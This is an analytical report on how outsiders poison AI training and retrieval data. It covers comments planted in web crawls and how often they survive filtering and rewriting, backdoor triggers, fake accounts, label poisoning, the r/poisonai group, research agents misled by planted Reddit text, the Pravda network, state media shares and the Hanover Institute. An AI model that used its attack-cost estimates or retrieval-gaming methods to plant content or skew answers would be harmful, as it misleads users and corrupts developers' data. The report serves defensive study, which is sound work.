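|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | about 6,180 |
| The planted comment survives crawling and text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,450 |
| The page passes the rules | 28.8% | about 1,280 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 520 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 240 |

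As a single calculation:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013

This is 0.13 per cent, or about one crawled page in 750.

The filters judge whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Having the language model GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts, hardly improved their survival. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a score nearly 300 times the minimum for its topic.

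### What could make the estimate wrong

The estimate covers every page in the crawl, including the great majority that have no comments, which a real attacker would skip. Among pages with comments, about 3.9 per cent of planted comments would reach the training set. A separate study found that 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor, which is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to post on about 6,300 pages with comments. If he chose pages without checking for comments, he would have to try nearly 190,000.

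A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages, about 23 per cent, took comments without an account. That count came from 100 files but included far more pages with comments than the main sample, so the two evidently used different counting methods, and the 23 per cent applies only roughly to the main sample. If the attacker could comment only on pages that require no account, the estimate would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. He could register accounts on some of the other pages, but moderators and spam filters would stop some of his comments on both kinds of page. The team posted nothing on live websites, so it could not measure either effect.

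The estimate is also uncertain because the team tested only one developer's filters. The English filter removes about 60 per cent of the pages that reach it. A developer building a multilingual model would leave it out, and intelligence agencies have more reason than most to collect in other languages. Without that filter, the estimate would rise to about 0.33 per cent if pages in other languages passed the quality filter at the same rate as English pages, but this assumption is untested.

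Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. To reach 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments, or nearly 70 million pages in a crawl of two billion. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to posts from strangers, but no plausible campaign would use all of it.

### Why advertisements did not work

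Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements through automated networks, usually without the site owner approving each one. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders. A network chooses the advertisement only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

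The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame, a separate web page displayed inside the first. Browsers keep a frame's contents apart from the surrounding page for security, so the advertisement's words never entered the page's own text. Another 5.6 per cent of slots contained ordinary text, none of it from advertisers. Two thirds of it was topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code.

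The study left out sponsored articles because publishers approve them and an attacker couldn't place them on enough sites to affect a whole crawl. But someone trying to influence what a model learns about one province might need only a few local news sites. A sponsored article on those sites would be ordinary text on the page, so the technical obstacle that stopped the other advertisements wouldn't apply.

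### Which planted text survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Two of the three kinds of planted text almost disappeared. A string of random characters, meant to make a model produce nonsense when a trigger appears, survived on 1.2 per cent of pages. A passage that repeated its own question word for word, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived on 1 per cent. The third kind was harmful questions and answers with a trigger attached. The harmful content survived 70 per cent of the time but the trigger only 6.7 per cent, and without the trigger the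 attacker can't switch the behaviour on.

Plain false claims survived rewriting much more often. Statements that one company's product was better than another's remained on 65.3 per cent of pages, although only about half of those kept their question-and-answer form. If a developer rewrote every page, the overall estimate for such claims would fall from 0.13 to about 0.09 per cent.

A false claim about a militia or an official is more like these statements than like a string of random characters, so rewriting probably gives an agency little protection against it. The paraphrasing model might be less reliable with an exact date or a military unit's number, but the study did not test this.

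### Whether the comments changed a model

Getting planted text into a training set works only if the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, the largest with 1.3 billion weights, on web text mixed with planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted side than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent.

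The largest model scored 52.5 per cent without planted text. It scored 71.5 per cent when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and 63.7 per cent when it made up 0.001 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that turns a base model into a chatbot. The scores fell to 54.0 and 53.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a tuned model trained without planted text.

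These planted texts labeled each speaker, as a transcript does, but most real comments have no such labels. Without the labels, the largest model shifted nearly as much during pretraining, but after tuning it scored slightly below the clean model. An agency that buys a finished chatbot may therefore be less exposed than one that tunes a base model for its own purposes, though the study did not test tuning on intelligence reports.

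An attacker would also need to plant many comments. If pages average 1,000 words, a 37.5-word comment makes up less than 4 per cent of its page, so even the lowest rate in the experiment would require a planted comment on about one page in 3,750. In a finished dataset of a billion pages, that is about 270,000 surviving comments. If one in 25 survives, the attacker would need nearly seven million attempts. A small dataset that an agency builds from social media would require far fewer comments.

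### How coordinated accounts enter a collection

Many large sites block crawlers, so collecting their posts in bulk usually means licensing them or buying a feed. According to Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* ("Can artificial intelligence be manipulated?"), Reddit agreed in February 2024 to let Google train models on its users' posts and has a similar agreement with OpenAI. Coordinated inauthentic accounts are run together but hide who controls them and pose as independent people. Their posts arrive through the same feeds as everyone else's.

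Agencies can't store everything, so they often collect posts that contain certain keywords. The operator of the fake accounts can guess many of the keywords, since someone watching a port will search for its name. If real users wrote 300 posts about the port last month, 100 planted posts would make up a quarter of the collection.

Twitter offered researchers a stream that was supposed to contain a random 1 per cent of all tweets. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that outsiders could get far more than 1 per cent of their own tweets into it. They could do this by timing their tweets, according to *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017), which puts the highest reported success rate at 82 per cent. In an example from a summary on the SpringerOpen blog, 100 of 125 manipulated tweets entered the sample. A researcher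 would normally take those 100 to represent 10,000 tweets, an 80-fold overestimate. In November 2016, during the US presidential campaign, 100 accounts were enough to distort the sample for the hashtag #trump. The result is ten years old and concerns one company's product, but an agency that buys a sample today still depends on how the seller draws it.

Collectors also use engagement to decide what to keep, for example by following trending topics. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes bots that pushed phrases onto Turkey's trending list and deleted their tweets before the phrases appeared there. On 19 May 2022, 1,666 of them deleted their tweets within the same minute. A system that starts collecting once a phrase is trending gets real people's reactions to the false trend but misses the bot tweets that created it.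 A system that collects continuously keeps those tweets, but an analyst can no longer check them on Twitter.

Commercial spammers use a slower method on Reddit. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that moderators of r/biohackers have noticed sellers of peptides and hormone treatments using accounts with long, ordinary posting histories to ask vague questions that many people have opinions about. Once a discussion has enough replies, other participants mention the brand in passing. The moderators believe the posts are really meant for AI search tools, which favour busy discussions. They now confine posts on these subjects to weekly threads.

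Fake accounts can also influence weak labels that depend on agreement among users. Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, suggested in the Forsal.pl article that AI systems may use Reddit's votes to judge how valuable and authentic a post is. A hypothetical rule might label a report "confirmed" when more accounts support it than dispute it. If *c* real accounts support the report and *d* dispute it, the attacker needs more than *d* − *c* fake supporters. With 20 real accounts in favour and 40 against, 21 fake ones are enough. Because only the gap between the two sides matters, small discussions on obscure subjects need the fewest fake accounts. No agency has said that it uses such a rule.

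### What hostile users do to a classifier

People have tried to teach chatbots bad behaviour for at least a decade. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and took it offline within a day after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, so Tay is poor evidence of how hostile data affects training.

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. They introduced errors into correctly labelled data themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong. Each user contributed about ten messages to a training set of 200, kept small to make the task difficult. They then tested the classifier on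 1,000 correctly labelled messages and averaged its error rate over the safe and unsafe classes, so that guessing would give 50 per cent.

The error was 4 per cent with only honest users. It rose to 31 per cent when half the users were trolls who reversed 80 per cent of their labels, to 21 per cent with trolls who labelled everything safe, and to 16 per cent with careless users who added random errors. Another group sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. This also raised the error to 21 per cent, but in this case most of the automatic cleaning methods increased it further, one of them to 38 per cent.

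Reversing 80 per cent of labels from half the users makes about 40 per cent of all labels wrong, which is a very high poison rate. In the same study, paid reviewers assessed conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They judged 31 per cent of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. A coordinated group could plausibly poison 40 per cent of a small collection about an obscure subject, but would struggle to do so for a widely discussed one.

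### Bots in topic models and sentiment scores

Analysts also use topic models, which group words that tend to appear together, to find the main themes in a large collection of posts. In some of these collections, bots wrote a sizeable share of the text. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* fitted a 12-topic model to 195,201 tweets about COVID-19, 9 to 10 per cent of which were written by bots. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* estimated that bots made up as much as 22 per cent of the accounts in a set of 54,919 tweets. The bots concentrated on news such as case numbers and deaths, while people wrote more about money and their own health. *Bow-Tie Structures of Twitter Discursive Communities* (2022) classified about 24 per cent of accounts as bots across several other Twitter datasets.

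These shares depend on how accurately the software identified bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticises Botometer, a widely used detector, because some accounts labelled as bots in its training data were human activists who had followed one another in bulk to gain followers. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) found the opposite error in a detector's training data, where 332 accounts labelled as human, about 1 per cent of the human examples, were probably bots.

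Even a large share of bots may not change the average sentiment of a collection of tweets much. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018) measured an average sentiment of −0.094 for bots and −0.049 for ordinary users. If bots wrote a fifth of the tweets, the overall average would be −0.058, only slightly more negative than without them. Bots and ordinary users mostly discussed similar topics, but only ordinary users discussed women's rights, and bots wrote much more about Trump. An analyst using the mixed collection would therefore estimate sentiment roughly correctly but might misjudge which subjects ordinary users cared about.

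To measure directly how suspected bots affect a model, a researcher has to run the analysis with and without them. *Topical alignment in online social systems* (2017) did this for a measure of how similar users' interests were, and removing likely bots barely changed the result. However, the researchers had already excluded accounts that mostly retweeted and accounts that posted more than 400 times a day, so the most obvious bots were gone before the comparison.

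### Volunteers who try to poison AI systems

Some people plant false text openly, as a protest against AI companies. The largest known group is Reddit's r/poisonai, which started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write absurd stories in the style of news or personal experience and hope that AI systems will absorb them. In one story, President Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President Vance bit him.

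Later that month, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written summary saying that Trump had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the summary cited an article on the site WKNA49, along with an unrelated ABC News report. WKNA49 had picked up the Reddit story and presented it as news. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that its summary feature, Search Assist, had been "deliberately tricked".

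The evidence points to retrieval poisoning as the cause of DuckDuckGo's false answer about Trump's death, although OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes it to data poisoning. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes its answer from what it finds. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported on 25 June that the models behind the company's AI products come from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That was 18 days after the supposed death, hardly long enough for a supplier to collect the story, train a model on it and release the model. The incident shows that a false story can pass from a forum to another website and then into an AI summary, but it is not evidence that any model's weights changed.

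An attacker can also plant text on a forum page that search tools already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on research agents, which are programs that run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17 to 23 per cent of the pages that three open agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the same few pages kept reappearing. The researchers altered search results before they reached the agents instead of posting anything online. In one test, they added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a result from a Reddit page about food in Austin, Texas. The agent's report then recommended the restaurant and cited Reddit.

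Adding as few as 13 words to one page's search result put an invented name in 38 to 51 per cent of the agents' reports when the search returned that page. When the agents read whole Reddit threads and the planted text was at most 4 per cent of a thread, the figure was still 30 to 53 per cent. An analyst who asks a similar agent about a small armed group might get a report that relies on one forum thread, but this is an inference, since the experiment covered subjects such as restaurants, investments and antivirus software.

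There is evidence that people intend to poison training data, but no reported effect. A second project, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026 and tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted training data. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source cited by Futurism. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter and review the data, and that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed. The article gives no measurements to support either claim.

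The r/poisonai posts are still online, where developers may collect them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is "clearly satire". A training set may include the text of a post without the forum name that shows it is a joke.

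## Publishing networks that write for crawlers

Website owners can publish as many pages as they like, without depending on moderators or on someone else's article, as commenters do. Governments have run news sites for decades. Some governments, and some people working in their interest, now also run sites that attract few human readers, and researchers suspect that these sites are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, calls this LLM grooming, mass publishing meant to shape the output of large language models.

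Most public claims about LLM grooming are based on chatbots' answers, which often came from a search, so they are weak evidence about the models' training.

### The Pravda network

The largest known example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which consists of hundreds of pro-Kremlin news sites. The sites mostly copy Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and translate the text by machine. Copying gives material from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik a new web address, which may get it past restrictions on the originals. The network has been active since 2014 and targets more than 80 countries and regions, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst.

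In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, or about 10,000 a day. Few people seemed to read them. The sites were awkward to use, and the English-language one drew only about a thousand visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch that the network might be writing for machines, but it also offered two explanations involving human readers. The operators might want to saturate the internet so that people see pro-Kremlin claims wherever they look. Or they might be relying on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly. It is also possible that someone pays the operators by the article.

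DFRLab is more confident in *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, where it calls the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain models. It points out that the English-language site is easy to copy. The site's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, links to a sitemap, which lists the site's pages so that crawlers don't have to find them link by link. But ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps to help search engines find their articles, so the sitemap is consistent with DFRLab's claim but is weak evidence for it. DFRLab cites no document or statement from the operators.

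### What Common Crawl copied and what a model learned

The operators' pages can affect training only if crawlers copy them. DFRLab searched Common Crawl's archives for material from several influence operations, then tested whether a large language model could reproduce it.

Common Crawl's archives held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had been growing since 2023, but Common Crawl began copying it much faster in late 2024, probably because its crawler had started to treat the domain as more valuable. The site grew faster than Common Crawl copied it, so the archives contain only part of it.

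Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release of Common Crawl, they would make up about 0.002 per cent of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and to do so more clearly in languages with less training data, but it did not test this. The prediction is plausible for narrow subjects, because the effect there depends on the planted share of pages on that subject, but nobody has measured that share for Pravda. DFRLab also cites the experiment with 250 planted documents, but that experiment installed a backdoor, which is different from changing what a model writes about Ukraine.

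For the recitation test, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A base model continues a text instead of answering questions about it. The researchers typed in the opening sentence of an article and compared the model's continuation with the original. A model that had not been trained on the article might produce text with a similar general meaning, but it would be very unlikely to reproduce whole passages.

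| Material | What Common Crawl's archives held | Result of the recitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No useful test possible, because most of it is newer than the model |
| RT article about "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelganger's site RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing recovered |
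| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without the article text | Nothing recovered |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' contact details |

The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. DFRLab thinks the model could recite it because Common Crawl had copied it 17 times. That is likely, but Meta removes duplicates and filters its data before training, so it is unclear how many copies remained. Other websites may also have carried the text. A model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about biological laboratories, and DFRLab did not test whether this one did.

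Doppelganger is a long-running Russian operation known for imitating the websites of Western news organisations. In *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of 32 of the domains behind such activity and said the Russian companies SDA, Structura and ANO Dialog ran it at President Putin's direction. The operation's site RRN had hundreds of times as many archived pages as the RT article had copies, yet the model recited none of the RRN text that DFRLab tried. DFRLab concludes that text in Common Crawl doesn't always end up in a model's training data. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or the model may have trained on each RRN page too few times to memorise it. In the second case, the model could still have learned a claim that was repeated in different words across hundreds of articles,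 and a recitation test wouldn't detect this.

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of connected Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Their sites load each article with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. DFRLab opened several archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text in any of them. The operators apparently didn't mean to keep their articles from the crawler, and a developer could change the sites' design quickly.

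Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases, which load as ordinary text. The model reproduced almost all of one, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War, timed for the US government's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. The model also gave the correct phone numbers and web addresses for companies in other releases. But press-release services distribute the same text to many websites, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

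DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its strongest evidence concerns RT and CGTN, state outlets that publish under their own names. It found archived pages from networks that hide their origin, but none of their articles in the model. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles came later. DFRLab says the model is about two generations behind current ones. A fair test would need a newer base model of similar size, and developers seldom release those.

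### Pravda links on Wikipedia and X

Pravda material can also reach a training set through Wikipedia, a site that developers trust. DFRLab and CheckFirst used Wikipedia's public interface to find 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. About four fifths of the links were in Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580). English had 133, French 28 and Chinese 25. Bashkir and Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, had 28 and 25. Editors have added the links faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

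The link count doesn't show who added each link, whether the linked article is false, or whether the Wikipedia text repeats anything from it. Many of the pages with these links are biographies or chronologies of the war. On Ukrainian Wikipedia they include detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin network would be unlikely to promote. Some editors may have searched for a source on a local event and found a Pravda site first. DFRLab interprets the overlap between biographies in different languages as a sign of coordination, but translation between editions would produce the same pattern.

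If an editor copies a false claim from a Pravda site into a Wikipedia article, the claim can reach a model even when developers exclude the Pravda domain from their crawl, because they may still train on the Wikipedia page. Most training text also omits footnotes, so the model would learn the claim without the link that shows its source.

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can attach corrections called Community Notes to other people's posts. DFRLab and CheckFirst examined 153 notes that mentioned Pravda domains. Most cited the sites to debunk a claim or expose its Russian origin. About 25 dealt with a February 2025 story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors, including Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. No agency has said that it uses a weak label to mark often-cited domains as reliable, but one that did would count those corrections in Pravda's favour.

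### How much state media web crawls contain

The articles that Llama recited came from open state outlets, so it matters how much of the web those outlets supply. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets filtered from Common Crawl. FineWeb, which is in English, covers crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and the multilingual FineWeb-2 stops in mid-2024.

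Li and colleagues found the articles by matching the web addresses of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, against the pages in both datasets. The database sorts outlets into seven grades by funding, ownership and editorial control, and the researchers reduced these grades to two. "Controlled" outlets include RT and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, while "independent" ones include public broadcasters such as the BBC. The grade describes who controls an outlet and doesn't mean that its articles are false.

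The 118 million articles include repeated copies, and only 58 million are distinct. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can enter the dataset many times.

In English, state media made up 0.36 per cent of pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. The proportion of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 per cent. But controlled outlets' share of all English pages in the crawl hardly changed, going from about 0.14 per cent in 2013 (0.36 × 0.39) to 0.18 per cent in 2025 (0.19 × 0.93). The rise to 93 per cent is therefore not evidence of a large increase in propaganda.

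The share of controlled pages jumped twice in that period. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In late 2024 independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number because publishers had begun to block crawlers, which controlled outlets mostly did not do. When news organisations keep their work out of AI training, state-controlled outlets therefore make up more of what remains. Developers could recover some of the loss by licensing news from those organisations, but not if they rely on free crawls.

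The labels are also weak because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The 2022 grades give a rise from 33 to 82 per cent, so most of the increase remains.

State media takes up far more of the text in some other languages. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

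| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% | 2.8% |
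| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

One in ten pages of the Uyghur text comes from a controlled outlet, compared with about one in 570 pages of the English text. Several of these languages matter to intelligence agencies, and a model trained on FineWeb-2 would learn them partly from government-controlled news outlets. The Uyghur figure could include Radio Free Asia as well as Chinese state media, because American broadcasters now count as controlled. Russian and Chinese have lower shares, at 1.0 and 0.2 per cent, because so much other text exists in both.

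The totals by country show how much a government can add by publishing for foreigners. Russian outlets supplied 8.26 million pages in English, second only to US outlets with 15.7 million, and 6.22 million in other languages, more than any other country. Li and colleagues also compared a selection of articles from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets. In English there were 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones, about 53 to 1. When they sorted the articles' facts into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 topics contained facts from the Russian side only. The two sides were much closer in their own languages, with 31,000 articles against 17,951.

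The imbalance affects the wording in a model's training data. A Russian outlet writes that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one writes that Russia annexed it. The 53 to 1 ratio counts only state media and leaves out private newspapers in Britain and the United States that also cover the war, so it is not the ratio in the training data as a whole. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media moves a model's answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

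The 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets are about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because FineWeb's makers had already filtered their pages and DFRLab counted raw ones. But filtering would tend to shrink the state media total, so the real gap is probably wider. A developer worried about Russian government claims in English training data would do better to start with RT than with Pravda. The Pravda network could still matter for a story that RT never ran, or for a developer who has excluded RT by name but not the sites that copy it.

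### What tests of chatbots can show

The claims about Pravda that attracted the most attention came from people who asked chatbots questions. DFRLab's 2025 study tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity would warn users about material from the Pravda network. None did, even though some of the sources they cited were reports exposing it. ChatGPT also cited a Pravda site to an open-source analyst who had asked about transgender statistics and wasn't looking for the network. In both cases the chatbots linked to pages they had just found, so the results are evidence about retrieval.

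The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's test of March 2025. NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network to ten chatbots, each in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who openly wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33 per cent repeated the false claim, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent gave no answer either way.

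NewsGuard tested claims that it knew the network had published, and two of its three question forms pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, so the 33 per cent figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda. The test also doesn't show how the claims got into the answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles, which points to retrieval in those cases. The other answers that repeated a claim might have drawn on training data, other websites or the wording of the question. In its study, DFRLab says NewsGuard found that AI tools had "incorporated" millions of the network's records, but a test of this kind can't establish that.

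Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and found that about 5 per cent of answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that mentioned the sites described the claims as disputed or unverified. The researchers attributed the bad answers to data voids. This study, too, mainly tests retrieval, meaning which sites a chatbot finds and cites.

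The data void explanation is that chatbots may repeat Pravda sites when they find no other sources on a topic. Suppose a Telegram channel invents an incident in a small Ukrainian town, and 30 Pravda sites copy the story. No newspaper reports it, so a chatbot that searches for the incident finds only the 30 copies and may summarise them. If the same chatbot searches for who started the war, the 30 sites compete with thousands of others and disappear from the results.

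The two studies used different claims, chatbots and wording, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent doesn't mean that either is wrong. They also disagree less about Pravda than the debate around them suggests, because LLM grooming is a theory about the publisher's intent and a data void is a reason why a chatbot repeated its claims. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day in dozens of languages will fill many data voids whether or not it means to.

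The difference matters more when someone has to correct the answer. If a data void caused the error, publishing an accurate article about the town may be enough to correct it, because the chatbot will find the article the next time it searches. New articles won't reliably correct a claim in the model's weights. Alyukov and colleagues' result is less reassuring for intelligence analysts, who are more likely than most people to ask about the small town.

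### The Hanover Institute and other sites built for chatbots

Like Russia, Israel has an interest in chatbots' answers, and it has hired at least two firms whose work reporters have linked to AI. The better documented case is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank. Politico exposed it in August 2026 in a report that the AI Incident Database lists as *Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions*.

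The Guardian then analysed the site's output. Ynetnews' *124 reports in nine days* says that Hanover published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words, with 73 of the reports published on 12 and 13 August. The reports have no named writers, and the Guardian could not find the institute registered as a legal entity anywhere. For *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but the rate of about 14 long reports a day also suggests that AI wrote them.

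Nearly every headline is a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" For example, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) opens with a paragraph that contains the answer, followed by key findings with percentages, sections headed by further questions, a table, a note on methods, frequently asked questions and academic sources. Retrieval programs look for short passages that match a question, and nearly every part of this page would suit them. The site also had an llms.txt file, which is a guide for AI systems to what a website contains and how to read it.

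The Rothschild report is right on its main point, the rejection of an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. It says that ChatGPT rejected the theory in all 20 forms of the question, while 56 per cent of the relevant posts in a Reddit search supported it. The Guardian criticises the site for slant. When human rights groups accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid, the reports often add that no court has issued a final verdict. The newspaper counted 20 reports that do this. It also found one 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments cited 454 times across 88 reports, including some about land registration and the death toll in Gaza. A fact-checker who tests individual statements would pass much of this text, and software that removes false claims would probably miss it too.

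Unlike the Pravda sites, Hanover names its sponsor. According to a notice at the bottom of the page, Piro, a New York media company, distributes the material for Havas Media Germany, which acts for Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam. US law requires firms that do publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file copies of what they distribute. Hanover says it files every report, according to The Jerusalem Post. The department's list of Piro's filings names the same German company and Israeli agency, and by 4 September the materials on it were numbered up to 60.

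The filings are less clear about money. Several news reports connect Hanover with $900,000 that Israel agreed to pay Piro. Piro's registration, filed in June (U.S. Department of Justice, *Exhibit A to Registration Statement*, 2026), includes the work order for that sum. The work order covers a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" for social media, with $400,000 for video production and the rest for strategy, supervision, advice and measurement. Neither Hanover nor AI appears in it. Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza*, relying on Politico, reports that, according to later filings, more than a dozen Hanover articles were part of a $100,000 campaign whose stated aim was to educate the American public with factual, sourced material.

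The evidence that Piro had chatbots in mind comes from outside the contract. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company advertises "AI Story Optimization" and says it writes content to suit the way language models assess credibility. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, wrote on LinkedIn in July that his team had spent months working out how chatbots generate answers. He told Politico that the work for Israel was meant to put accurate facts on the public record and counter misinformation.

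Reporters disagree about whether it worked. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. When The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, the answer relied heavily on the site. But Midlane reports in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* that Novara Media asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions and none of them used Hanover. A chatbot's search results can change with the wording, the day and the user's location, so a handful of questions can show that chatbots can cite Hanover but not how often they do.

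All of these tested retrieval, because Hanover's reports were too recent to be in any released model's training data. The reports could enter the training data of later models if crawlers copied them.

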